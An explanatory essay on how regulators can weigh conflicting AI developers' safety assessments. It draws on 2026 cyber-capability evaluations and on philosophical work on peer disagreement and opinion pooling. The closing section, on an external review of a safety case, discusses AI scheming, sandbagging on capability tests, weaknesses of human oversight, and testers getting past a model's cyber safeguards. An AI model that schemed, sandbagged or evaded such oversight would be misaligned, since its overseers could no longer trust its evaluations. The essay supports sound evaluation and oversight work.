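# How regulators should weigh conflicting safety assessments from AI developers of comparable expertise

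## What the conflict is and who has to judge it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and publish their conclusions. A safety assessment is such a conclusion together with the tests and reasoning behind it. One developer may judge a model safe to release while another, with similar staff, computing power and experience, judges the same model or a similar one too dangerous. An assessor, meaning a regulator, public institute or appointed reviewer that did not build the model, then has to decide what to believe and what to do. Philosophers have studied this problem as disagreement between equally good judges, and statisticians have studied it as a question of how to combine expert opinions. Two release decisions in April 2026 are a concrete example in AI.

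### Two release decisions in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, attributes this decision largely to the model's skill at attacking software. Mythos Preview had found zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases had built working attacks on those flaws. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work, under a programme named Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had access at first, and in June the company began adding about 150 more.

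In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Anthropic also said it wanted safeguards able to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs" before it offered models of this class widely. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained on Anthropic's behalf, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, that the company had worried most about the model's ability to turn single flaws into usable attack components and then join them into a complete attack.

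Anthropic did, however, judge catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview to be low, and it noted that its voluntary rulebook for such risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model.

Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) rated the model's cybersecurity capability as High, the level below Critical on the company's own scale. A Critical model could, among other things, develop working zero-day attacks of every severity against many well-defended real systems without human help. To rule this out, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 try to develop attacks on widely used, hardened software, including browsers, with a large computing budget. The model kept up research campaigns for several days and produced credible leads, but it did not independently produce a complete working attack. According to OpenAI, the model's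 main weakness was its judgement about exploit development, such as which leads deserved more effort.

The company released the model with several safeguards. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second monitoring model reads those and blocks high-risk answers. Verified security professionals can apply for fuller access. OpenAI's internal advisory group found that these safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

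Within three months each company had moved some way towards the other's position. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on 9 June that Anthropic had released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests. OpenAI began its next release, GPT-5.6, as a limited preview for trusted partners at the US government's request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, accompanied the launch at scale. Some of the difference between the companies in April was therefore about timing, particularly when each thought its safeguards were ready.

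### How alike the two models were

If Mythos Preview was much more dangerous than GPT-5.5, both companies may have been right. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of the model on isolated hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours, and Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The institute warned that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems but not how it would fare against strong ones. OpenAI reported the institute's findings on GPT-5.5 in that model's system card, with much the same caveat.

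The broadest comparison is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI, which merged about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and measured how far each model stood above the trend since early 2025.

| Measure | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's expert-level hacking tasks, average success | 73% | 66.7% (± 15.9) | AI Security Institute; OpenAI |
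| UK institute's 32-step network attack, complete runs | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | AI Security Institute; OpenAI |
| CyScenarioBench, long attack scenarios built by the private evaluator Irregular | 29.2% | 26% | Epoch AI; OpenAI |
| Lead over trend on the combined index | about 7 months | about 3 months | Epoch AI |

The models look close on the first three measures, but Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. It gave two reasons why others had missed the gap. Some testers had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a stronger one. Several older benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so two models of unequal strength could both score near the top. The estimates are still imprecise, and the 90% interval for Mythos Preview's lead (3 to 13 months) overlaps with the one for GPT-5.5's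 (1 to 5 months).

Finding flaws is a separate skill from exploiting them, and Epoch AI could not establish that Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at finding them. The number of severe vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations rose to 262% above the 2025 baseline in May. But Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million of computing credit, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

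The two models are thus comparable in some respects but not in others. OpenAI ruled out its Critical level because GPT-5.5 was weak at developing exploits, the skill in which Mythos Preview seems to have been furthest ahead. Part of the apparent conflict in April 2026 may therefore simply reflect reasonable judgments about two different systems.

### What developers can disagree about

In April 2026 each company was judging its own model. An assessor facing such a conflict has to establish how similar the models are before asking whose judgement is better, and the comparison above shows how much work that takes.

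The conflict is simpler when two developers assess the same model, as could happen if one company tested a rival's product through its public interface. If their conflicting estimates cover the same harm, period and safeguards, they cannot both be accurate, and further testing of the model would provide evidence about both.

Developers may also disagree about a method or a type of safeguard. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was less able than its predecessors to control its written reasoning on request, and that this raised the company's confidence in monitoring such reasoning for misconduct. Anthropic wrote in the same month that oversights in its evaluation process had put it at risk of overestimating how reliable that kind of monitoring is. Each company was reporting on its own models, so the statements do not contradict each other. But if the companies made opposite general claims about the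 technique, the assessor's answer would affect every model whose safety relied on it.

These conflicts can be about different questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes a process in which a company assesses what a model can do and whether its mitigations work, then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The first two are questions of fact, however hard the answers may be to measure. For example, the UK institute's testers found a way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before launch. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration fault prevented the institute from verifying the final version. People who disagreed about whether those safeguards worked would still be disagreeing about a fact.

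Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much risk to accept, because they weigh the interests of defenders, ordinary customers and possible victims differently. OpenAI argued for wide access partly on the ground that it should not have to decide centrally who may defend themselves, while Anthropic preferred to give a chosen group of defenders a head start. An assessor gains little by treating such a difference as an error or by averaging the two positions.

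The Forum also points out that results from different testers are hard to compare because the field lacks technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities. The UK institute's scores for Mythos Preview were still rising when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process. A tester who set a lower limit would have rated the model less capable, and an assessor might have mistaken this difference in set-up for a difference in judgement.

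The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) makes a related distinction between disagreement over belief and disagreement over action. Its example is a doctor whose colleagues are evenly split between surgery and medication. She can suspend judgement on which is better, but she cannot avoid acting on one course or another, because the patient goes without surgery while she deliberates. A regulator is in the same position, because the model is either on the market or off it while the regulator decides.

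### Who the assessors are

Several kinds of organisation do this work, and their legal powers differ greatly. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test models before release. For GPT-5.5, both received a version that refused fewer requests, so they could see abilities that refusals would otherwise hide. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Private evaluators add specialised tests. Irregular examined GPT-5.5's hacking skills, SecureBio its knowledge of biology, and Apollo Research its tendency to deceive.

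Assessors, too, can differ in emphasis. OpenAI says that the US centre's specialists saw a marginal increase in cyber capability from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5, while the UK institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a network attack that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed to complete.

### Credences, peers and two sorts of evidence

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose developer A's credence that releasing a certain model would cause serious harm is 1%, and developer B's is 10%. Both are assessing the same model, with the same safeguards, over the same period, and using the same definition of serious harm. One definition in use at Anthropic for regulatory purposes includes more than 50 deaths in a single incident or a billion dollars of damage. Out of a thousand such releases, A would expect ten to cause serious harm and B would expect a hundred. If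 the law tolerated a risk of up to 5%, the release would be legal by A's estimate but not by B's, even if both developers agreed with the 5% limit.

The example is hard because A and B are epistemic peers, meaning they are about equally likely to be right on the question. They need not be equal in every respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists factors that affect a person's chance of judging correctly, such as ability, evidence, time and bias, and an advantage in one may offset a weakness in another. For instance, Developer A may know how the model was trained, while B has better testers.

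It also matters when one makes the comparison. The encyclopedia describes two students, Janice and Danny, whose homework answers often differ. When they do, each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20%. So before Danny sees Janice's next answer, he has reason to think that if they differ, she is as likely to be right as he is. Someone else might regard an acquaintance as equally well informed about the climate, yet already be sure that if the acquaintance denied global warming, the acquaintance would be wrong. That person treats the acquaintance as an equal in general, but not when they disagree. An assessor who rates A and B as equals until B says something unwelcome is doing the same.

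Developers are presumably rarely exact equals in expertise, and an assessor can seldom show that they are. The encyclopedia suggests that this may matter less than it seems. Two people hardly ever weigh exactly the same, but someone who has no idea which is heavier will plan much as if they did. Likewise, an assessor with no good reason to favour A or B faces nearly the same problem as one who knows they are peers.

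The assessor has two kinds of evidence. First-order evidence concerns the question itself, such as the model's scores, transcripts of attempts to defeat its safeguards, and reports of misuse. Higher-order evidence concerns how well somebody has judged that question, such as the fact that a competent developer looked at the scores and arrived at 10%. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, whose argument the encyclopedia summarises, separated three statements: that a proposition is true, that a body of evidence supports it, and that a competent peer believes it on the basis of that evidence. Kelly held in 2005 that we can learn something from the peer's belief about how strong the evidence is, but nothing further about whether the proposition is true. One of his reasons was that counting both the evidence and the belief formed from it counts the same material twice.

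Defenders of a more conciliatory view reject Kelly's conclusion, but an assessor still faces a practical risk of double counting. If it has studied A's test results in full and then adds A's conclusion as separate evidence, it may be giving one set of experiments the weight of two.

### The novice and the two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably trust one of two rival experts over the other. Scientists can judge each other using their own opinions about the field, giving credit to a colleague who they think keeps getting things right. Goldman's novice has no such opinions, or none firm enough to use. A government institute with its own laboratory is hardly a novice about scores on hacking tests, but it is much closer to one on questions such as how a safeguard will hold up over a year of public use, or what happened during training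 it didn't observe. Goldman examined five sources of help for the novice.

The most obvious evidence is the arguments the experts exchange. Many of their premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still see whether one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. That is some indication of superior knowledge, though a fallible one, since polish and speed can be coached. It also requires the experts to engage with each other. System cards are written about a company's own product, so an assessor who wants to see A respond to B's reasons for 10% will probably have to ask for it.

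Agreement by further experts seems an easy way to break a tie, but Goldman showed with a short piece of probability theory that head-counting can mislead. Let H be a claim, such as "this model is safe to release", and let expert X accept it. The weight of X's opinion is a ratio:

P(X accepts H, if H is true) ÷ P(X accepts H, if H is false)

When a second expert, Y, agrees, one multiplies this by a further ratio:

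P(Y accepts H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y accepts H, if X does and H is false)

If Y simply follows X, the two probabilities in the second ratio are equal, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. If an evaluator would approve 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, its approval has a ratio of 3 and raises the probability that a model is safe from 50% to 75%. Approval from a second evaluator of the same quality who ran separate tests would raise that to 90%, but mere endorsement of the first report would leave it at 75%. Y can also add evidence by reading X's reasoning and looking hard for faults, because Y might have caught an error that X missed.

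Goldman's third source is appraisal by people who judge expertise, including the degrees and accreditations they confer. There is less of this in AI than in medicine or engineering. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that outside assessment is a relatively new field and that few organisations can do it rigorously.

Evidence about experts' interests is often easier to find. Goldman cited a 1999 study of cancer drug research, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such evidence helps most when only one of the experts has something to gain. But A and B both sell AI models, and a commercial interest does not always lead a developer to play down risks. Sceptics accused Anthropic, for example, of exaggerating how dangerous Mythos Preview was. A bias shared by a whole field is even harder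 for an outsider to detect.

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best source of evidence. Anyone may later be able to check a prediction that only an expert can make today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. Claims about AI capability can become checkable in this way quite quickly. Within about two months, outsiders could check Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in exploit development, and Epoch AI found that it held up.

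Claims about rare harm take far longer to check. Some people pointed out that the release of GPT-5.5 had led to no cyber catastrophe, and the running example shows how weak such evidence can be. A release causes no serious harm 99% of the time if A is right and 90% if B is right, so one harmless release favours A by a factor of only 1.1. One harmful release would favour B by a factor of 10. It would take 25 harmless releases to favour A as strongly, assuming each carries the same risk independently of the others.

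## The case for giving both assessments equal weight

If an assessor has compared developers A and B on their arguments, interests and past predictions and found nothing that favours either, the obvious next step is to give their conclusions equal weight. Philosophers call the general idea the equal weight view, and they developed it mainly for people who are themselves parties to a disagreement. In that form, it holds that someone who learns that an epistemic peer disagrees should give the peer's opinion as much weight as their own.

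### Why equals should count equally

Two friends who judge horse races equally well watch the same finish, and each becomes confident that a different horse won. Suppose one of them could reasonably remain 70% sure that she was right. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that this friend would then have some evidence that she is the better judge, because she would count the race as one that she probably got right and the other friend got wrong. Over many such disagreements, she could become extremely confident that she was the better judge without ever learning which horse had won a race. Elga considers that absurd, and concludes that she should think herself and her friend equally likely to be right.

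The same argument applies to a regulator. Suppose it has no reason to think developer A more reliable than developer B, but gives A a 70% chance of being right whenever they disagree. After twenty disputes, it would estimate that A had been right in about fourteen. It might then cite that record as a reason to trust A in the next dispute, even though the record would consist entirely of its own rulings.

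Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, defended a similar view using the example of a restaurant bill. Five people agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. One diner works out in her head that each owes $43, while a friend gets $45. The two have done this many times and usually agree, and when they have differed, each has been right equally often. Neither is tired, and neither has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely to be right.

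Neither diner may assume that her own answer is correct and conclude that her friend made a mistake. Christensen's principle is that one should explain a disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute. But if the friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the first diner could dismiss that answer. Comparing a share with the total is a much more reliable check than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently skipped it. An assessor can likewise discount a developer that claims a failure rate of one in a million after running a hundred tests.

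Much of the resistance to the equal weight view concerns what a party to a dispute can see from the inside, so it doesn't apply to a regulator with no opinion of its own. Christensen quotes the philosopher Richard Foley, who thought it deeply misleading to treat such conflicts as "neutral arbitration between conflicting parties", but a regulator in this position is a neutral arbiter. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of Jon Matheson's defence of the view, observes that a third party to such a dispute would see no reason to prefer either side. Christensen compares the parties to the owners of two identical watches, one reading 4:10 and the other 4:20. Neither owner should trust a watch more because it is on her own wrist, and the regulator has no watch of its own to favour.

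### From equal weight to a number

The diners can divide their credence between two answers, but it is less clear what it means to give equal weight to the probabilities A and B reported, 1% and 10%. Elga noted that the equal-weight view, despite its name, does not in general call for averaging. As he states it, a person's probability of being right should equal the probability they would have given, before thinking the issue through, to being right in a disagreement of that kind.

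In *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues take the essence of the view to be a condition called anonymity, which requires the combined figure to depend only on the numbers and not on who gave them. The figure would therefore be the same if A had said 10% and B had said 1%. Many formulas meet this condition. Statisticians use the term "opinion pool" for a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one.

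The linear pool is the ordinary average, and the philosopher Weber describes it as the standard interpretation of equal weight:

(1% + 10%) ÷ 2 = 5.5%

The geometric pool works with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A's odds of serious harm are 1/99 and B's are 1/9. The assessor multiplies the odds and takes the square root:

√(1/99 × 1/9) ≈ 1/29.8, a probability of about 3.2%

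This is a midpoint in terms of ratios. The pooled odds are 3.3 times A's, and B's odds are 3.3 times the pooled odds.

Bayesian combination works back from each report to the evidence behind it. It requires a prior, which here means the credence that the assessor and both developers held before A and B ran their own tests. If those tests were independent, the formula that Easwaran and colleagues give for such cases amounts to this:

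combined odds = (A's odds × B's odds) ÷ prior odds

If the shared prior is 5% (odds of 1/19), the combined risk is about 2%. If it is 0.5% (odds of 1/199), the combined risk is about 18%.

| Rule | Combined risk | Within a 5% limit? | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 5.5% | No | One developer is right and the assessor cannot tell which |
| Geometric pool | 3.2% | Yes | The two reports together carry about as much evidence as one |
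| Bayesian, shared prior 5% | 2% | Yes | Separate tests, and everyone started at 5% |
| Bayesian, shared prior 0.5% | 18% | No | Separate tests, and everyone started at 0.5% |

All of these calculations treat A and B the same. Under a 5% legal limit, the choice of calculation would decide whether the company could release the model.

### How the answer can exceed both reports

The combined risk can be higher than either developer's estimate, even though B, the more worried one, said only 10%. If both companies started at 0.5%, both found something worrying. A's tests roughly doubled the odds of serious harm, and B's multiplied them by 22. Someone who has both sets of evidence should multiply the starting odds by about 44, which gives 18%. If the companies started at 5%, A's tests were reassuring and cut the odds to about a fifth, while B's doubled them, so the combined risk is below 5%.

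Easwaran and colleagues use the term "synergy" for a combined result outside the range of the reports, and they defend it with an example from Christensen. A doctor who is 97% sure of a drug dose asks an equally good colleague, who independently reaches 96% for the same dose. Averaging the two figures would make the doctor slightly less confident, even though the colleague agrees. Multiplying the odds gives 99.8%, because it is very unlikely that both doctors misjudged the case so badly.

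In the doctors' case, Easwaran and colleagues use their simplest formula, Upco, which leaves out the prior. This amounts to a prior of 50%, so any report below 50% counts as evidence against the event. Applied to A and B, Upco would give a risk of about 0.1%, which is absurd for a harm that everyone considered unlikely from the start. The version with a prior avoids this. They illustrate this version with friends in Southern California who all know that it is sunny there 80% of the time. If one of them reports a credence of 80% in sunshine on Saturday, the others learn nothing new.

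An assessor who wants to use the Bayesian rule should therefore ask each developer what it believed before it began testing. The answers may explain most of the dispute. If A started at 0.5% and B at 5%, each company's tests roughly doubled the odds, and the two disagree almost entirely because they started with different estimates. The assessor can then start with its own estimate and double the odds once for each company's tests.

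The rule also requires the evidence to be separate. If A and B both relied on the same report from the UK's AI Security Institute, the assessor should include that report in the prior, so that it counts only once. When developers' errors are partly correlated, Easwaran and colleagues suggest raising each developer's odds to a power below one. A power of one half for each of two developers gives the geometric pool.

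Synergy is also out of place when the reports are estimates of a rate. Suppose A's testers got past a safeguard in 10 of 1,000 attempts and B's testers, using the same methods, did so in 100 of 1,000. Together they succeeded in 110 of 2,000, or 5.5%, exactly the linear pool. If B had made only 100 attempts and succeeded in 10, the combined rate would be 1.8%, and an equal average would give B's smaller sample too much influence. (A tenfold gap between large samples should also make an assessor doubt that the methods really were the same.)

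Multiplication can also combine opinions about rates if each developer reports how probable it considers each possible rate, rather than a single figure. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, discuss a proof that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying in this way effectively adds another person's evidence to one's own. They show that laypeople can sometimes use the method to resolve disagreements between experts.

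### Known defects of the linear pool

The linear pool is easy to explain and needs no prior, which is an advantage for a public body. Its best-known defect is that the result can depend on whether new evidence arrives before or after the averaging. Suppose a new test gives a result that is ten times as likely if the model would cause serious harm as if it would not. If A and B take account of it before reporting, A moves from 1% to 9% and B from 10% to 53%, and their average is 31%. If the assessor averages the original reports first and then takes account of the test, it gets 37%. The geometric pool gives 25% in either order. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) traces two unwelcome consequences of Elga's framework to this kind of dependence on order.

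Averaging can also lose a point on which both experts agree, such as that two events are independent. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two people who are about to see two coins tossed. One gives each coin a one-third chance of heads, the other gives each a two-thirds chance, and both are sure that the first toss has no effect on the second. If someone averages their probabilities for each pair of outcomes and then sees the first coin land heads, their averaged probability of heads on the second rises from 1/2 to 5/9. Likewise, suppose A puts the risk of each of two unrelated harms at 1% and B puts each at 10%. An assessor who averaged their forecasts in this way would start at 5.5% for each harm, and would raise the second to 9.2% on learning that the first had occurred.

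How serious these defects are depends on what the average represents. If the assessor believes that either A or B is right about the model but cannot tell which, the first harm is evidence for B, and concern about the second harm should rise. Similarly, B had considered the bad test result more likely than A had, so an assessor who averages first and updates afterwards in effect moves some weight from A to B. If 5.5% is instead the assessor's own settled estimate for each harm, the assessor has no such reason to treat the first harm as a sign of the second. The linear formula does not distinguish between these two situations.

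Another problem with averaging opinions one at a time is that the result depends on the order in which they arrive. Take three people with credences of 30%, 50% and 80%. If the first averages with the second and then averages the result with the third, she ends at 60%. If she meets them in the other order, she ends at 52.5%. A single average of all three gives 53.3%. One proposed remedy is to average everyone again whenever a new opinion arrives. Easwaran and colleagues doubt that this is workable for an individual, who would have to remember how many people had shaped each of her beliefs, but a regulator that keeps records could do it easily.

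### A midpoint that nobody holds

Neither A nor B believes the risk is 5.5%, so an assessor who adopts that figure may be taking a position nobody has argued for. In the restaurant example, the midpoint would be $44, which neither diner reached. Christensen recommends dividing one's credence between $43 and $45 rather than adopting the midpoint.

An assessor can do the same by recording a 50% chance that A's figure is the true risk and a 50% chance that B's is. Together these give a 5.5% risk for a single release. After 25 similar releases without serious harm, the assessor should be about 92% confident in A's figure and should lower its estimate for the next release to 1.8%. An assessor who had recorded only "5.5%" would have no basis for that revision.

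### What the numbers leave out

Averaging also discards the reasons behind each report. Suppose A and B both reported a 10% risk, after starting from a shared prior of 5% divided equally between cyberattacks and biological misuse, and that at most one of these harms can occur. The linear pool gives 10% whatever their reasons were. If both companies assigned 9% to cyberattacks and 1% to biological misuse, their separate tests support each other, and Bayesian combination gives a total risk of 28%. If A assigned the 9% to cyberattacks and B assigned it to biological misuse, each company's tests count against the other's main worry, and the total is only 8%. If the assessor applied the Bayesian rule to the two totals without the breakdown, it would get 19% in both cases.

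Defenders of equal weight still expect people to consider each other's reasons. Elga agrees that everyone should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind. He asks how far disagreement alone should move someone who does not know the other side's reasoning or does not find it compelling. Much of the literature on opinion pools similarly assumes that the experts have already met, explained themselves and revised their figures until nobody wants to change them further. An assessor who averages the figures in two published system cards has skipped that discussion. If B has found a way past the safeguard that A's 1% figure depends on, A should hear of it and report again before anyone combines the numbers.

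### Peers who have seen different data

Many philosophers count people as epistemic peers only if they share all their evidence and interpret it equally well. Feldman and Warfield (2010), introducing a collection of essays on disagreement, concede that this rarely if ever happens. Rival companies are especially unlikely to meet the standard, because each can see its own training records and usage logs but not its competitor's.

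Christensen replies that peers need equally good evidence, but not the same evidence. Two pollsters who get conflicting results from separate but comparable samples should each move towards the other's result, because either sample might be unrepresentative. This helps only an assessor who can tell that the two bodies of evidence are comparable. Machuca (2024), who defends a sceptical position, argues that people in real disputes usually lack good information about the quality of their opponents' evidence and the reliability of their opponents' judgement, and he favours suspending judgement.

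Ignorance of this kind gives an assessor a reason to treat A and B alike, but not to trust either very much. An assessor who doubts both companies should weight them equally but stay closer to its own prior. In the example with a prior of 0.5%, taking the fourth root of the factor by which each company's tests changed the odds would reduce the combined risk from 18% to 1.3%. This large change would rest on a guess about reliability, and an assessor who makes it should say so openly.

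Elga points out another obstacle with the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. Because Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of these connected questions, she does not regard Beth as a peer on abortion, however intelligent and well informed Beth may be. Developers' disagreements can be connected in the same way. A company that expects benchmarks to predict real attacks may also differ from its rival on how well monitoring works and how quickly criminals adapt. If the assessor has firm views on those questions, it will already rate one developer above the other, and on Elga's view it should then give that developer more weight.

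### Exaggeration

A developer that knows its figure will go into an average has a reason to overstate it. If B believes the risk is 10% but reports 40%, the linear pool rises from 5.5% to 20.5%. A can lower the average much less, because its figure is already close to zero. If B reports 10% and A reports 0.01%, the average only falls to just over 5%. For rare harms, the linear pool therefore favours developers that want a higher estimate, including a company that would like to delay a competitor.

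The geometric pool has the opposite weakness, as it is more sensitive to very low estimates. If B reported 40%, the combined risk would rise only from 3.2% to 7.6%, but if A reported 0.01%, it would fall to 0.3%. A report of zero from A would make the combined risk zero whatever B reported, so an assessor who uses this pool needs a lower limit on the figures it will accept.

Easwaran and colleagues offer a correction for predictable bias. Their example is a basketball fan who is always too hopeful about her team. A friend who knows this can treat her report of a 60% chance of winning as neutral, and count only higher figures as good news. If B tends to report 5% for models that the assessor would put at 1%, the assessor can treat 5% as B's neutral figure. A report of 10% from B would then roughly double the assessor's odds of serious harm, instead of multiplying them by 11 as it would if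 the neutral figure were 1%.

This correction works when a developer exaggerates out of habit, but much less well when it exaggerates strategically, since a developer that expects the correction can exaggerate further. The assessor also can't dismiss a report of 40% the way the diner dismissed $450, because no simple check rules it out. But the assessor can refuse to pool any figure that comes without the tests behind it. B would then have to show results that make 40% plausible, and A could try to reproduce them.

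## The case for examining the evidence directly

An assessor that insists on seeing the tests behind B's figure could also judge those tests itself. If the tests are sound and show a serious risk, A's figure of 1% hardly seems to matter. On this view, the assessor should form its opinion from the test results and arguments, and give the developers' verdicts little independent weight.

### Kelly's argument

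In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, the best-known philosophical defence of this approach, Kelly argues that someone who has thoroughly examined the evidence on a question need not become less confident merely because an epistemic peer disagrees. On his view, what is reasonable to believe depends on what the evidence supports, so if two people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, the more reasonable one is typically the one who has read it correctly.

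The case for equal weight rests on the symmetry between the two people. Kelly replies that once both have looked at the evidence, one may have weighed it better on this occasion, which would break the symmetry. They can still be peers, just as one of two equally skilled chess players can win a game.

Kelly illustrates the point with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice that divides philosophers. A student studies every known argument and finds that the people she meets are split about evenly between the two answers. Kelly then imagines a world with exactly the same arguments, in which everyone happens to find the same answer convincing. He thinks it very doubtful that the student should reach a different conclusion in that world, because once she has the arguments, the number of people who accept them adds nothing to her evidence.

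Kelly does not dispute that an onlooker who knew only that two equally competent judges disagreed would treat them equally. A regulator is in the same position when it has read only the two headline figures, but it becomes more like the student once it has worked through the tests.

Kelly also accepts that other people's opinions deserve weight when those people have seen more of the evidence, have studied it more carefully or are less biased. The economist Robert Aumann proved that people who start with the same probabilities and update them in the standard way cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Kelly takes from this work the insight that another person's opinion can be a sign of evidence one has not seen. Developers hold training records and usage logs that a regulator usually lacks. So even by Kelly's argument, a regulator can set A's verdict aside only to the extent that it has seen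 what A has seen.

### The total evidence view

By 2010 Kelly had moved to a more moderate position, which he called the total evidence view. On this view, the reasonable conclusion depends on both the first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question, and the higher-order evidence, which includes the opinions of peers. Their relative importance varies from case to case, and the agreement of many independent peers can outweigh a person's own reading of the first-order evidence.

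Suppose the test results support a risk estimate of 20%, but both developers misread them, and A estimates 1% and B estimates 10%. An assessor that averages the two gets 5.5%, which is further from 20% than B's estimate. On the total evidence view, two misreadings do not make 5.5% reasonable. An assessor that has read the tests correctly should end up well above 5.5%, though perhaps below 20%, because two competent teams' lower estimates are some reason to doubt its own reading.

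The view has no formula for how far below. That is awkward for a public body that has to explain its decisions, and much then depends on how well the assessor can examine the evidence in practice.

### Testing a safety case

Developers increasingly present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders can test one. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all, on a case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had little contact with the company, which clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

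DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It claimed that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in, to cause such harm. It also claimed, based on test results, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The conclusion follows if both claims are true, so a reviewer has to check whether they are.

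A reviewer starts by establishing exactly what the developer claims. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers of its case chose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether the claim covered the language model alone or the model with its tools and memory. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not said what would make the case expire, although the case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers actively try to improve.

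This step can remove a conflict. If A's 1% covers use by one research team and B's 10% covers use across a large company, both figures may be right.

The next step is to check the logic. Two reviewers each took one branch of DeepMind's argument, checked every step and then criticised each other's work. They listed defeaters, safety engineers' term for doubts or facts that would undermine a claim. They found undefined terms, steps without a stated justification, and several defeaters that DeepMind had identified itself but not resolved. DeepMind considered its conclusion sound for the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

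The reviewers then looked for facts that would disprove a premise. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same exceptional stealth. Barrett and colleagues considered this an intuitive analogy rather than evidence and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, privileged access and a failure of the ordinary checks were enough to cause the damage without anyone hiding anything.

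The CrowdStrike outage is a better counterexample than Knight Capital's loss, which was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its claim concerned deliberate harm. But the CrowdStrike outage shows that a single change can do more than a billion dollars of damage after passing ordinary checks. A model trying to cause harm might therefore need to escape notice only once, and DeepMind would have to explain why that takes exceptional stealth.

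The reviewers also built the opposing case. They deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, a technique they took from the engineer Nancy Leveson, because people who write a safety case tend to look for confirmation. They produced three counter-cases:

- DeepMind's tests cannot establish that a dangerous ability is absent, partly because the company had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.
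- Human oversight is weaker than the comparison with employees suggests, since AI systems can produce more than people can check and tend to share the same faults.
- Tests of a product are not enough by themselves. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about the organisation and its working methods.

An assessor with two conflicting developers has an advantage here, because B may already have written much of the case against A.

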